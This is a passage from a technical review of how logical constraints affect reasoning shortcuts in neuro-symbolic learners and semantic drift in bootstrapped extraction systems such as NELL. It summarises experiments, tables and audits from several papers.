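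A version that chose outputs at random repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, using about seven labels, but neither version repaired SDD-OIA within 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues relate this failure to the hardness of repair. But each round of the procedure they describe settles an output that was still open, so it should finish in at most 21 rounds on SDD-OIA. The failure probably has more to do with how they encoded the benchmark.

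Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, raises a separate problem with the shape and driving benchmarks. The symmetry analysis applies one relabelling to all outputs, even though colours, shapes and materials have separate lists of labels. Xu tested the CLE4EVR rule that two objects must match in colour, shape and material, which allows 12 combinations and therefore 66 pairs of them. Symmetry accounted for only six pairs when all the values were numbered from a common list, but for all 66 when each output could have its own relabelling. Whether two shortcuts count as the same mistake under different names therefore depends on whether the outputs must share a relabelling, though Xu does not claim that the published shortcut counts are wrong.

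Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and found that their shortcuts occurred where the rules implied they would. All 94 involved a product of zero, because when one digit is 0, a model can misread the other and still get the right product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, every shortcut involved 7 instead. Designers can therefore check the rules in advance for cases where a concept doesn't affect the outcome, and use their concept labels there.

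### Satisfying a rule by never using a concept

An if-then rule is broken only when its first part holds and its second part doesn't. A learner can therefore satisfy the rule by never asserting the first part. For example, a system that never classifies anything as a beverage satisfies the rule "Every beverage is a food."

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all sixes and gave the learners a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. The learner trained with one method, Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty for breaking the rule during training, satisfied the rule by never classifying a rotated six as a 9, and it recognised none of the sixes.

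A network trained without the rule classified about two thirds of the rotated sixes as 9s, which is what they look like. The penalty removed this correct classification instead of teaching the network what a six is.

DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised no sixes. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of them, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%, but on a second collection of digits these figures fell to 57% and 42%. Takemura and Inoue credit their result partly to tying each network output to one logical statement, but they point out that NeurASP does this too and still failed.

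Another of their experiments shows that even constraints with only one solution may not be enough. A network had to learn the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1 but leave three possible readings of the other digits. For example, the network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The two best methods identified 41% of the digits, about what they would get by reading every 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit incorrectly.

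Adding the constraint 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended reading. NeurASP then reached 97%, but Takemura and Inoue's method reached only 68% and needed two further sums to reach 99.5%. The other four rule-based methods stayed below 30% whatever the constraints. Any reading that satisfies the sums gets the zeros and ones right, so scores that low suggest that training failed to satisfy the constraints. So even when the rules determine the concepts, a particular training method may not learn them. All of these tests used small images of digits, and the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other data.

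### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, the data that would expose a wrong concept may arrive long after the system has learned it, or never. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that learn a sequence of tasks. The data and the rules can change between tasks, but the concepts are supposed to keep their meaning. These systems can store only a few old examples, so they risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills while training on new data.

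Logical rules help reduce forgetting. In an ordinary network, the final layers, which turn features into answers, are the most prone to forgetting. A neuro-symbolic system uses fixed rules for that step, so it can't forget how to do it. The rules also narrow down what each concept could mean.

Marconato and colleagues measured this benefit on a sequence of nine digit-addition tasks designed to contain no shortcuts. They used a standard rehearsal method, which stores some old examples and trains on them again alongside new ones. After the last task, DeepProbLog gave the right sum for 68% of examples from all nine tasks. A network that had to learn addition for itself was right on 19%, although it had concept labels for a tenth of its data and DeepProbLog had none.

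Their first theorem explains why the rules do not also prevent shortcuts. DeepProbLog fits the training labels as well as possible if and only if, for every example, it gives probability only to combinations of concepts that the rules allow for that example's label. The intended combination is always allowed, but if others are too, the training objective does not favour the intended one, and the model can learn any of them.

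One example is a system that must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task shows only gray and red objects, and the system learns a concept for each. The second shows only green and blue ones. The system could learn two new concepts, but it can also treat green as "gray" and blue as "red", and every answer will still be correct. Training again on stored examples from the first task won't help, because the system still answers those correctly. The mistake appears only when the system has to compare colours from different tasks, such as gray and green.

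This is very close to semantic drift. The concept "gray" widened to "gray or green" even though every label was correct and every rule was satisfied. The absence of data showing gray and green together was enough to cause this.

A two-task version with digits shows how a network settles on a particular shortcut. The first task contains only even digits, in four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If a network reads 0, 2 and 4 as t too high, and 6 and 8 as t too low, all four sums still come out right for any whole number t from 0 to 5. The systems often ended up with t = 5, which turns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 into 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9. When the second task introduced the odd digits, the systems used each odd number as the label for two different digits.

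### Concept labels and concept rehearsal

In COOL, the remedy that Marconato and colleagues propose, people label the concepts in a few examples from each task. The system also stores some examples with the concept probabilities it gave them at the time, and later training penalizes changes to those probabilities. Unlike ordinary rehearsal, which protects the system's answers, this protects the concepts behind them.

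A second theorem supports the penalty. The system's average loss over all tasks is at most a weighted sum of its loss on the current task, the previous model's loss on the earlier tasks, and a term proportional to how much its concepts have changed on the old examples. So a system that learns the new task and keeps its concepts stable also does well on the old tasks, if the previous model did. The theorem holds whatever the rules are. But stability preserves wrong concepts as well as right ones, so the system needs the labels first.

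The main test, on images of three-dimensional objects, had five tasks, each with two new colours and two new shapes. The system had to decide whether two objects matched in colour, shape, both or neither. The table compares COOL with DER++, a strong rehearsal method that stores past outputs and correct answers but no concepts. Both used DeepProbLog. The figures are percentages after the fifth task, and the last column covers pairs of objects in combinations that did not occur in training.

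| Examples with concept labels | Method | Correct answers | Correct concepts | Correct answers on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DER++ | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| None | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| 1% | DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| 10% | DER++ | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
| 10% | COOL | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

With concept labels for 1% of the examples, COOL and DER++ answered equally well on the kinds of examples they had trained on. Someone who monitored only the answers would not have known that COOL had the right concepts and DER++ had mostly wrong ones. Without concept labels, COOL failed too, since it had no correct concepts to preserve. Ten times as many labels did not help DER++, because each new task overwrote what it had learned from them.

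Few labels were needed, about 12 examples per task. In the two-task digit test, about 30 labelled examples per task raised COOL's concept accuracy to 78%, compared with 49% for DER, a close relative of DER++. However, COOL gave fewer correct sums on the training tasks (68% against 76%), which is the score developers usually watch. People also had to label examples from every new task, so the labelling continues for as long as the system meets new concepts.

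### Later work

Researchers have since reduced the number of labels needed in some tests. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a network compare new inputs with labelled prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, they raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on the concepts from 4% to 96% on a digit task, and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes. In their theoretical argument, they assume that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. That may be reasonable for digits, but "not a city" covers many unrelated kinds of phrase, and airports may well lie close to cities in the representation.

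The way data are sampled also affects how likely shortcuts are. *LTLZinc* (2025), a framework for building continual-learning tests with rules about time, includes a digit-addition comparison in which shortcuts are fairly unlikely when a system sees enough independently drawn examples. A simple change in the sampling makes them much more likely. A system that learns over a long period rarely gets independently drawn examples, because its data depend on what people are writing at the time and on what it has already learned.

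*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), lists continual learning among the settings in which wrong concepts do the most damage. It notes that people tend to assume a symbol called "pedestrian" means pedestrian, because in ordinary logic programming it does. The survey describes how to prevent wrong concepts effectively without expensive labelling as an open problem.

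None of this work followed a system for years. The longest sequence in the 2023 experiments had nine tasks, and people supplied the correct answers throughout. NELL went through more than a thousand rounds, mostly using labels it had produced itself. It also had far more relations per category than these tests, which should leave fewer shortcuts. The theory does not determine which of these differences matters more in practice.

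## Controlled comparisons of coupled and uncoupled learners

The most direct way to find out what constraints contribute is to run the same learner with and without them, using the same seeds and text. Most of the evidence comes from information extraction, where a learner builds lists of names and facts from text.

Mutual-exclusion bootstrapping, which Curran, Murphy and Scholz introduced in 2007, is the strict form of mutual exclusion. It runs Riloff and Jones's loop for many categories in parallel, and each word or pattern stays in the first category it is assigned to. Murphy and Curran report that in the best of the 2007 experiments, 78% of the first 50 words in each category were correct. They also measured the effect of "stop classes", extra categories such as foods and jewels added only to absorb words that other categories tend to drift into. Average accuracy was 75% with the stop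 classes and 69% without.

The method was then tested on 25 categories from WordNet, a lexical database. These categories cover most English nouns, so nearly every word belonged to one of them. On average, only 44% of the first 50 words in each category were correct, with 98% for locations and 12% for "cognition". The method did well on narrowly defined categories, whose members appear in similar contexts. Where such contexts were lacking, having a full set of competing categories did not make up for it.

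### The Coupled Pattern Learner

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues compared coupled and uncoupled versions of two extractors that became parts of NELL, in *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning for Information Extraction* (2010). One of them, the Coupled Pattern Learner, reads ordinary sentences. In each round it goes through four steps for every predicate:

1. Extract. It collects the noun phrases that occur with recently promoted patterns, and the patterns that occur with recently promoted phrases.
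2. Filter. As in the 2009 system, a candidate must occur at least three times as often with its own predicate's patterns as with rival ones, and a relation must pass its type check.
3. Rank. It orders phrases by the number of promoted patterns they occur with, and patterns by an estimate of their precision.
4. Promote. It accepts at most 100 phrases and five patterns, each of which must have the support of at least two promoted items.

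The three-to-one rule is more tolerant than strict mutual exclusion. Suppose "Phoenix" occurs 60 times with city patterns and 15 times with sports-team patterns. The ratio is four to one, so "Phoenix" remains a candidate city, whereas a strict rule could discard it for occurring with both. If it occurred 25 times with team patterns, the ratio would be 2.4 to one, and the learner would wrongly drop it as a city.

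Step 3 estimates a pattern's precision as the share of its occurrences in which a promoted phrase fills the gap. If "mayor of X" occurs 1,000 times, 600 of them with phrases already on the city list, its estimated precision is 0.6. Like Riloff and Jones's score, this estimate rises when false members get onto the list. Only the filter uses evidence from outside the predicate. The uncoupled version has no filter, so it can check a category only against that category's earlier output.

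The other extractor works on lists and tables. It sends a few accepted members of a category to a search engine, finds pages where they appear together, and learns the strings that come before and after them on each page. Anything else that appears between the same strings becomes a candidate for the category. A page that lists cities and countries in the same format would therefore make countries candidates for the city category. The coupled version uses members of mutually exclusive categories as negative examples and rejects lists that are too general.

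A third program combines the two and promotes a fact only if both extractors propose it and it breaks no constraint.

### What coupling gained and cost

Each learner ran for ten rounds. Carlson and colleagues then sampled 30 promoted facts per predicate, and three people judged each one. For categories, the pattern learner had an average precision of 78% with coupling and 41% without it. The list extractor had 78% with coupling and 59% without. For relations, the pattern learner reached 89% with coupling and 69% without.

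A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate of any single predicate's precision. If the true precision is 78%, the estimate can easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. The averages over many predicates are much more reliable. Carlson and colleagues also used sign tests, which count the predicates on which each version did better, regardless of the margin. Most but not all of the differences were statistically significant, and coupling did not help some predicates.

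The gain had a cost in facts found. The coupled pattern learner promoted about 360 phrases per category on average, and the uncoupled one about 960, close to the maximum of 1,000 that ten rounds allow. Multiplying these averages by the average precision gives a rough idea of what the lists contained:

| Pattern learner | Promoted per category | Correct (approx.) | Wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
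| Uncoupled | 960 | 390 | 570 |
| Coupled | 360 | 280 | 80 |

Coupling removed about six out of seven errors, but it also removed more than a quarter of the correct facts. This is a good tradeoff for a system that trains on its own output, because a missing city does far less damage than a false one.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of coupling somewhat, because the lists differ in length. Bootstrapping learners usually promote their best candidates early and become less reliable as the list grows. The uncoupled learner's first 360 phrases may well have been more than 41% correct, so some of the gap could be due to the coupled learner stopping sooner. Still, stopping sooner is part of the filter's effect, since it leaves fewer candidates to promote.

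When both extractors had to agree, category precision rose to 90%. That roughly halves the error rate of either extractor alone, but independent errors would have reduced it much further. If one candidate in ten truly belongs to the category, an extractor with 78% precision accepts a member about 32 times as readily as a nonmember. If a second extractor had the same precision and erred independently, about 99% of the facts both accepted would be correct. This calculation is crude because the combined program also changes what each extractor trains on. But the shortfall is consistent with later measurements by Platanios and colleagues, who found that NELL's classifiers erred together far more often than independent ones would.

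### Applying the constraints afterwards

In these experiments the filter acted in every round, before an error could produce others. The same rules are much less effective when applied only after the learner has finished. Li, He and colleagues tested this in 2018 in *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, using a large collection of pairs like "a dog is an animal", which a program had extracted over many rounds from sentences containing "such as". Of the approximately 10,500 pairs they labelled under 20 concepts, only 43% were correct.

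Removing every pair that broke a mutual exclusion rule was safe, because 91% of the removed pairs were wrong. But it caught only 16% of the errors and raised precision to just 46%. A type check caught 15% of the errors, and 94% of the pairs it removed were wrong.

In one of their examples, a true pair led to false ones. The program had stored that chicken is an animal. It then misread a sentence about "common food from animals such as pork, beef, and chicken" and added pork and beef as animals too. A filter inside the loop might stop the spread by catching an early error, but a filter applied afterwards can catch only the false pairs that themselves break a rule. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can declare all the exclusions among millions of concepts, so many false pairs broke no rule.

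Their own method looks for the entries that set off drift, such as "chicken", and undoes the false extractions that followed. It removed 91% of the errors, and 97% of what it removed was wrong, which raised precision from 43% to 89%. The detector still uses mutual exclusion, but only as one of several clues. It counts how many incompatible concepts also contain an entry, and combines this with evidence about what the entry led the program to extract.

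Exclusion rules can also remove too many correct items. Li and colleagues found that, on a Chinese data set of facts about people and organisations, the rules caught 84% of the errors but kept only 40% of the correct items.

### Weighing NELL's facts together

A filter checks one candidate fact at a time and treats earlier decisions as settled. Joint inference instead searches for the set of facts that best fits all the evidence and constraints at once. *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic* (Jiang, Lowd and Dou, 2012) applied joint inference to the facts NELL had collected after 165 rounds.

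Markov logic attaches a weight to each logical formula. The probability of a complete assignment x of true and false to all the candidate facts is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which formula i holds, wᵢ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a formula has a weight of 1, each additional case in which it holds makes an assignment about 2.7 times as likely. The constraints have infinite weight, so an assignment that breaks one has probability zero. The evidence has finite weights, based on the confidence that NELL gave each fact. Because strong evidence can outweigh weak evidence in either direction, it no longer matters which fact arrived first.

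That problem occurred with the phrase "Los Angeles county". NELL first promoted it as a city, and the exclusion rule then blocked the label "county", which had stronger evidence. Joint inference could compare the two labels and choose the better-supported one.

Jiang and colleagues tested 23 predicates, mostly about sports, on 4,511 hand-labelled facts. They used another 9,887 labelled facts to learn how far to trust NELL's confidence values. The table gives precision, recall (the share of correct facts that a method accepts) and F1 for facts with a probability of at least 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) measures how well a method ranks correct facts above incorrect ones across all cut-offs.

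| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL's own promotions | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.673 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.804 | 0.726 | 0.939 | 0.819 |
| Recalibrated confidence and constraints | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.946 | 0.828 |
| Recalibrated confidence and labelled pattern evidence | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| The same, with constraints | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
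| Constraints and pattern evidence, no human labels | 0.840 | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.721 |

Recalibration raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.819, and the constraints then added only 0.009. They improved the ranking more, raising AUC from 0.804 to 0.874. The gain was similar (0.823 to 0.899) when the system also had human-labelled evidence about which text patterns were reliable. These results understate what constraints do in NELL as a whole, because NELL had already used the same rules to choose what to promote, and the experiment measures only the added effect of applying them again, jointly.

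Precision fell from 0.801 to 0.736 as recall rose from 0.580 to 0.946. This raised F1 and might suit someone who wanted a large database. But Jiang and colleagues cleaned the facts once and did not return them to the learner. If NELL had retrained on everything the system accepted, the share of false facts in its training examples would have risen from 20% to 26% in this sample. A stricter cut-off could have avoided this, and the better ranking would have made it more useful.

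The version without human labels is the fairest test of constraints as a substitute for supervision. It ranked facts better than NELL did, but only 69% of the facts it accepted were correct. Of the versions with constraints, only the one that had learned from people which patterns to trust had higher precision than NELL. That version still ranked facts worse than NELL on seven of the 23 predicates. Its AUC for the cities where teams play, a relation without training labels, fell from 0.718 to 0.467.

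### Two hundred rounds

The drift that constraints are meant to prevent may take more than ten rounds to appear. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, ran a learner for 200 rounds on about 16 million medical abstracts. Each round, it added at most five terms to each of ten categories, including diseases, antibodies and tumours. All the runs kept these ten categories mutually exclusive and rejected terms that resembled the latest additions far more than they resembled the first hundred. The runs differed in whether the learner also had rival categories, such as animals and organisms, which one of two experts had chosen. The table gives the percentage of correct terms, by the order in which the learner added them.

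| Terms | No added rivals | First expert's rivals | Second expert's rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 79.5 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| 201–400 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| 401–600 | 64.7 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| 601–800 | 61.9 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| 801–1,000 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| All 1,000 | 68.6 | 82.8 | 77.8 |

These lists are all equally long, so the gain cannot come from stopping early. Added rivals raised overall precision by 9 to 14 percentage points. Precision was similar with either expert's choice of rivals over the first 200 terms, but differed by more than 16 points over the last 200. For tumours, precision was 40% without added rivals, 49% with the first expert's and 16% with the second's. A short trial would have shown little of the later difference between the two sets of constraints.

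Choosing the rival categories was also a form of human supervision. The first expert had picked categories that caused drift in preliminary runs. McIntosh reports that, in related work, a biomedical expert spent about 15 days finding such categories and adjusting their seeds by trial and error. Someone had to see where the learner drifted before writing the rules, which then ran without supervision.

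Their benefit also depended on the seeds. With hand-picked seeds, the first expert's rivals raised precision over the last 200 terms from 62.1% to 79.8%. When McIntosh replaced those seeds with ten random sets of correct terms, the same rivals raised it only from 58.5% to 61.7%. McIntosh and Curran had already found in 2009 that one learner's precision over the first 100 terms could vary from 79% to 94% depending on the seeds. They warn that comparing algorithms on a single set of seeds is unreliable, even over several categories.

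Learners with the same exclusion rule can also drift at very different rates, depending on how well they choose among the candidates the rule allows. In *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition*, McIntosh and Curran compared the original method with a version that favours patterns and terms with a strong statistical association and keeps its early patterns in use. Both treated the categories as mutually exclusive and had the same stop classes. Precision fell from 76% in the first hundred terms to 50% in the fifth hundred with the original method, but only from 87% to 84% with the new one. Either change alone raised precision over the first 500 terms from 59% to more than 76%, and the two together raised it to 88%.

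Under strict exclusion, more labels could lower precision. When McIntosh and Curran gave the improved learner 100 seeds per category instead of five, its precision over the first 200 terms fell from 89.5% to 72.2%. More patterns matched terms in two categories, and the program discarded all such patterns, including useful ones.

The improved learner drifted in a longer run of 200 rounds. McIntosh and Curran found that its precision was 90.3% for the first 200 terms, 82.3% for terms 401 to 600, and 62.0% for the last 200. The average over all 1,000 terms was 78.6%, almost the same as the 78% that Carlson and colleagues measured for coupled categories after ten rounds. An average this high can therefore include recent additions that are much less precise. For a system that will keep learning, the precision of the latest facts matters more than that of the whole list because it shows whether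 the list is getting better or worse.

Carlson's learner could produce up to 1,000 entries per category in ten rounds, and McIntosh's could produce the same number in 200. McIntosh's learner therefore retrained on its own output many more times, and NELL did so more than a thousand times. Carlson's ten-round experiment is good evidence that coupling prevents many errors at the start, when the accepted examples are still mostly right. It cannot show whether precision later levels off or keeps falling, or whether the designers have included the rival categories that will matter later. McIntosh also built a program that automatically creates rival categories by grouping the terms it has rejected for drifting. In one configuration it created five, the earliest in round 83.

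## Error audits of NELL, 2010 to 2017

NELL ran far longer than any of the controlled comparisons, and its developers twice had people judge samples of what it had learned. The two audits measured different things. In the first, the share of NELL's new beliefs that were correct fell from 90% to 57% in about two months. In the second, a score for the quality of its predictions rose from about 0.30 to 0.55 over roughly six years. Neither audit included a version of NELL without constraints.

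### One round of learning

In each round, several programs, or modules, use NELL's current beliefs to look for new facts, and each attaches a confidence to what it proposes. The Knowledge Integrator promotes some of these facts, NELL stores the rest as candidates, and the modules retrain on the enlarged set of beliefs. The version that Carlson and colleagues audited in 2010 had four modules:

| Module | Evidence | Limits |
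|---|---|---|
| Pattern learner | Words around a name, in 2 billion sentences from the web | Drops patterns that are too general |
| List extractor | Lists and tables on web pages | 5 searches per category and 10 per relation in each round, with 50 pages per search |
| Spelling classifier | Words, capital letters, prefixes and endings | Only categories with at least 100 beliefs; at most 30 new facts per category in each round |
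| Rule learner | Existing beliefs | Ran every ten rounds; a person approved or rejected each rule |

The pattern learner calculated its confidence from c, the number of promoted patterns that a candidate occurred with:

confidence = 1 − 0.5ᶜ.

This is the chance that at least one pattern is right, if each is wrong half the time and their errors are independent. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so four patterns passed the Knowledge Integrator's threshold of 0.9 without support from another module. Four patterns that all pick up the same kind of spam would also give 0.9375, even though their errors are not independent. The list extractor used the same formula, counting page templates instead of patterns.

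At least two modules supported about 57% of the beliefs in the first audit, and the rest had only one supporting module. The Integrator could promote up to 250 facts per predicate in each round but rarely reached that limit.

Mitchell (2010) described this cycle as an approximation to expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to them. Full expectation maximisation would re-estimate every possible fact each time. NELL considers tens of millions of noun phrases, which could form about 10¹⁷ relation facts, so it works with a small but growing subset.

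According to Mitchell and colleagues, when a belief changed in later versions of NELL, the Integrator re-examined only the beliefs that a constraint linked to it directly. The effects reached more distant beliefs over several rounds.

A single fact can take years to pass through this process. Hugging Face's *Never Ending Language Learning (NELL)*, a public copy of the knowledge base, lists "Aspect Medical Systems" as a biotechnology company. The list extractor proposed this in round 215, in February 2011. The Integrator promoted it in round 1,103, in March 2018, after the pattern learner had also proposed it, based on phrases such as "research support from X" and "educational grant from X". Those phrases also fit foundations and government agencies, so they were weak evidence that Aspect Medical Systems was a biotechnology company.

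### The first 66 rounds

For the first audit, Carlson and colleagues gave NELL 123 categories and 55 relations. In 67 days, it completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about categories. It promoted almost 10,000 beliefs in the first round and a few thousand in each later round.

The researchers divided the run into three periods of 22 rounds and drew 100 beliefs at random from those promoted in each period. Several people judged the beliefs and discussed disagreements. They counted as correct facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach, and names with a stray adjective, such as "today's Chicago Tribune". The ranges and numbers of wrong beliefs in the table are calculated from the published figures.

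| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Precision in the sample | 95% range | Wrong beliefs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 83–94% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 61–79% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 47–66% | 32,700 |

The samples are small, but precision almost certainly fell. The first drop, of 19 percentage points, is much larger than chance would explain. The second, of 14 points, has a margin of error of about 13 points, so its size is very uncertain.

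Weighting the three periods by number of beliefs gives the overall precision of 74% that Carlson and colleagues report in their abstract, with a margin of about 5 points. This average describes the whole knowledge base after 67 days, which the modules would train on next, but it shows less about how NELL's precision was changing. About half of all the wrong beliefs came from the last 22 rounds, when more than four in ten new beliefs were wrong.

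This was also the closest NELL came to running on its constraints alone. Apart from providing the seeds and the ontology, people only spent a few minutes at a time approving or rejecting rules proposed by the rule learner, and they approved 92% of these rules. Nobody corrected individual beliefs, and NELL could not retract them.

### A few predicates caused most of the decline

Carlson and colleagues also checked seven categories and seven relations, chosen at random from those with at least ten promoted facts. For each, they judged 25 facts per period, or fewer if NELL had promoted fewer than 25. The table shows seven of the fourteen predicates. The other seven had a precision of at least 86% in every period.

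| Predicate | Precision, rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 | Facts promoted, rounds 1–22 | Facts promoted, rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 40% | 20% | 0% | 584 | 2,472 |
| City | 92% | 80% | 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| Magazine | 96% | 68% | 80% | 1,235 | 664 |
| Vertebrate | 100% | 100% | 96% | 1,196 | 714 |
| Athlete plays for team | 100% | 100% | 100% | 113 | 39 |
| Product type | 28% | 44% | 20% | 35 | 195 |
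| Team won trophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 119 | 174 |

With 25 facts per cell, a precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the dip for cities may be due to chance, but the fall for card games is too large for that. Web pages about online casinos contain a lot of spam, and NELL accepted strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games.

The simple average over the fourteen predicates fell only from 88% to 84% and then 80%. Weighting each predicate by the number of facts promoted gives 92%, 83% and 59%, which is close to the result for the whole knowledge base. Without card games, the weighted figures are 95%, 87% and 89%. Most of the decline in this group came from card games, a failing category that grew quickly while growth slowed in accurate ones such as cities. The fourteen predicates account for less than a tenth of the beliefs from the last period,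 so the decline elsewhere may have had different causes.

A category that has drifted into spam can gain new members almost without limit. Exclusion rules do little to prevent this, because a meaningless string of advertising words doesn't belong to any competing category. The type check on the product relation was weak because the second argument only had to be an "item", one of the most general categories in the ontology. The pair ("Microsoft Office", "PC") therefore passed. Carlson and colleagues suggest that a narrower category would have made the check stricter.

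They give two explanations for the overall decline. One is that NELL finds the easiest facts first, so it needs better extractors to keep the same precision later. This would affect any learner, even one whose concepts were still exactly right. The other is semantic drift, in which NELL's mistakes lead to more mistakes.

The audit does not separate the effect of harder material from that of drift. If harder material were the only problem, promotions in a category should slow as its easy members run out, as happened with cities. But NELL promoted four times as many card games in the last period as in the first, and none of the 25 facts that people checked was correct. That looks more like drift, although casino spam was probably common on the web from the start.

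### Twelve versions of NELL

The second audit, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2018, tested what NELL could do at different points in its history. This was possible because the knowledge base fully determines NELL's state. The team could take a stored knowledge base, have NELL retrain on it, and get back something close to the system of that time. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took the knowledge bases from 12 rounds between round 166 and round 1,026, the last from November 2016. NELL retrained on each one, together with unlabelled web text.
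2. Each of the 12 versions ranked its 1,000 most confident predictions for 18 categories and 13 relations, all from the original ontology.
3. The team left out every prediction on which NELL had received human feedback at any time.
4. For each version and predicate, they selected the top 10 predictions, 20 at random from places 11 to 100, and 20 at random from places 101 to 1,000.

Different versions often made the same predictions, so this produced about 350 different facts per predicate and about 11,000 in total. People judged each fact correct or incorrect. Because the facts were pooled, a fact that several versions had predicted received the same verdict for all of them.

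The score was mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a version ranks correct facts above incorrect ones. It is usually computed by going down each predicate's ranked list and recording, at each correct fact, the share of facts so far that are correct. The average of these shares is the predicate's score, and MAP is the mean score over all predicates.

Suppose three of five predictions are correct. If they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score is 0.92. If they rank second, fourth and fifth, the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is 0.53. The precision is 60% in both cases. A MAP of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the facts are correct. MAP can rise because more predictions are correct, because the correct ones rank higher, or both.

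Carnegie Mellon University reports that MAP rose from 0.30 to 0.55. Its report says this was measured over a sample of 31,000 beliefs, but that is the combined length of one version's 31 lists, and people judged far fewer. For each list, 20 judged facts represented the 900 predictions ranked 101 to 1,000, so the estimate for any single predicate is rough, though the average over 31 predicates should be more reliable.

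### What excluding corrected facts does

The evaluation excludes facts that received human feedback. Otherwise, a later version of NELL could score better just by repeating a correction, such as that a particular phrase is not a city.

The rule probably also makes the improvement look smaller. Almost all the feedback marked beliefs as wrong, and the team removed these items from the lists of every version, including versions that predated the feedback. An early version's mistake therefore did not count against it if someone noticed the mistake years later. Later versions had been through more correction, so they were less likely to have those mistakes on their lists.

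But the rule can't remove the indirect effect of feedback. When someone deletes a phrase that NELL wrongly labeled a city, the modules stop training on it and may reject similar phrases that nobody has checked, which remain in the test. So the second audit measures NELL with human correction, even though the test contains no corrected facts.

### Why the two audits are compatible

The first audit measured the precision of new beliefs, and the second measured how well each version could rank predictions from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues called a prediction in their test "novel" if it had received no human feedback, so a version could still score points for facts already in its knowledge base.

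The two measures can differ greatly for a category such as "country". NELL found most of the real country names within the first few hundred rounds but kept looking for more. Once a learner has found all the real countries, every further promotion is wrong, so the precision of its new beliefs is zero. Its average precision is still close to 1 if it ranks the real countries at the top of its list.

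Other categories have no such limit, but new members become harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL first found common emotions such as "gladness" and "loneliness", and later added rare ones such as "cavilingness" along with phrases that are not emotions. New beliefs can therefore become less accurate even while NELL gets better at telling emotions from other things. The second audit largely removes this problem, because every version can rank the easy facts first.

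The audits also weight the predicates differently. A category that adds many false members to the knowledge base makes up a large part of the first audit's sample. The second audit counts each predicate equally, so a complete failure in one of the 31 would lower MAP by at most about 0.03.

The two audits also cover different periods. The oldest version in the second audit comes from round 166, a hundred rounds after the first audit ended. There is no MAP score for the early rounds, when new beliefs were most accurate, or for the period when their precision fell. The system may already have drifted considerably by the time it scored 0.30, and part of the later rise could be a recovery.

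The second audit is still evidence against the worst outcome, in which years of self-training steadily made NELL less accurate on most of the 31 predicates. If that had happened, MAP should have fallen. People judged the facts against the ordinary meaning of each category, so NELL could not have improved its score just by becoming more consistent with its own errors.

The result does not show that new beliefs had become accurate again. Mitchell and colleagues do not report the precision of promoted beliefs by period, so no figure in the second audit is directly comparable with the 57% from the first.

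### What else changed

NELL changed so much between 2010 and 2016 that it is hard to know what caused the improvement. New modules are one likely cause. Carnegie Mellon University lists two that the team added between 2012 and 2017. OpenEval takes a candidate fact, searches the web for text about it and judges whether the text supports it. Learned Embeddings represents noun phrases and categories as lists of numbers, so that a phrase is close to the category it belongs to. On new noun phrases, its top-ranked category out of 293 was right 88% of the time, and Mitchell and colleagues credit the module with making NELL better at finding new facts.

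The description of the test doesn't make clear whether each version ran with the modules of its own time or with the newest ones. If the old versions ran with old modules, part of the rise in MAP comes from better software. If all 12 ran with the same modules, the rise comes from training on better knowledge bases, which is more relevant to drift. Even then, better software could have contributed indirectly, because the newer modules had helped build the later knowledge bases.

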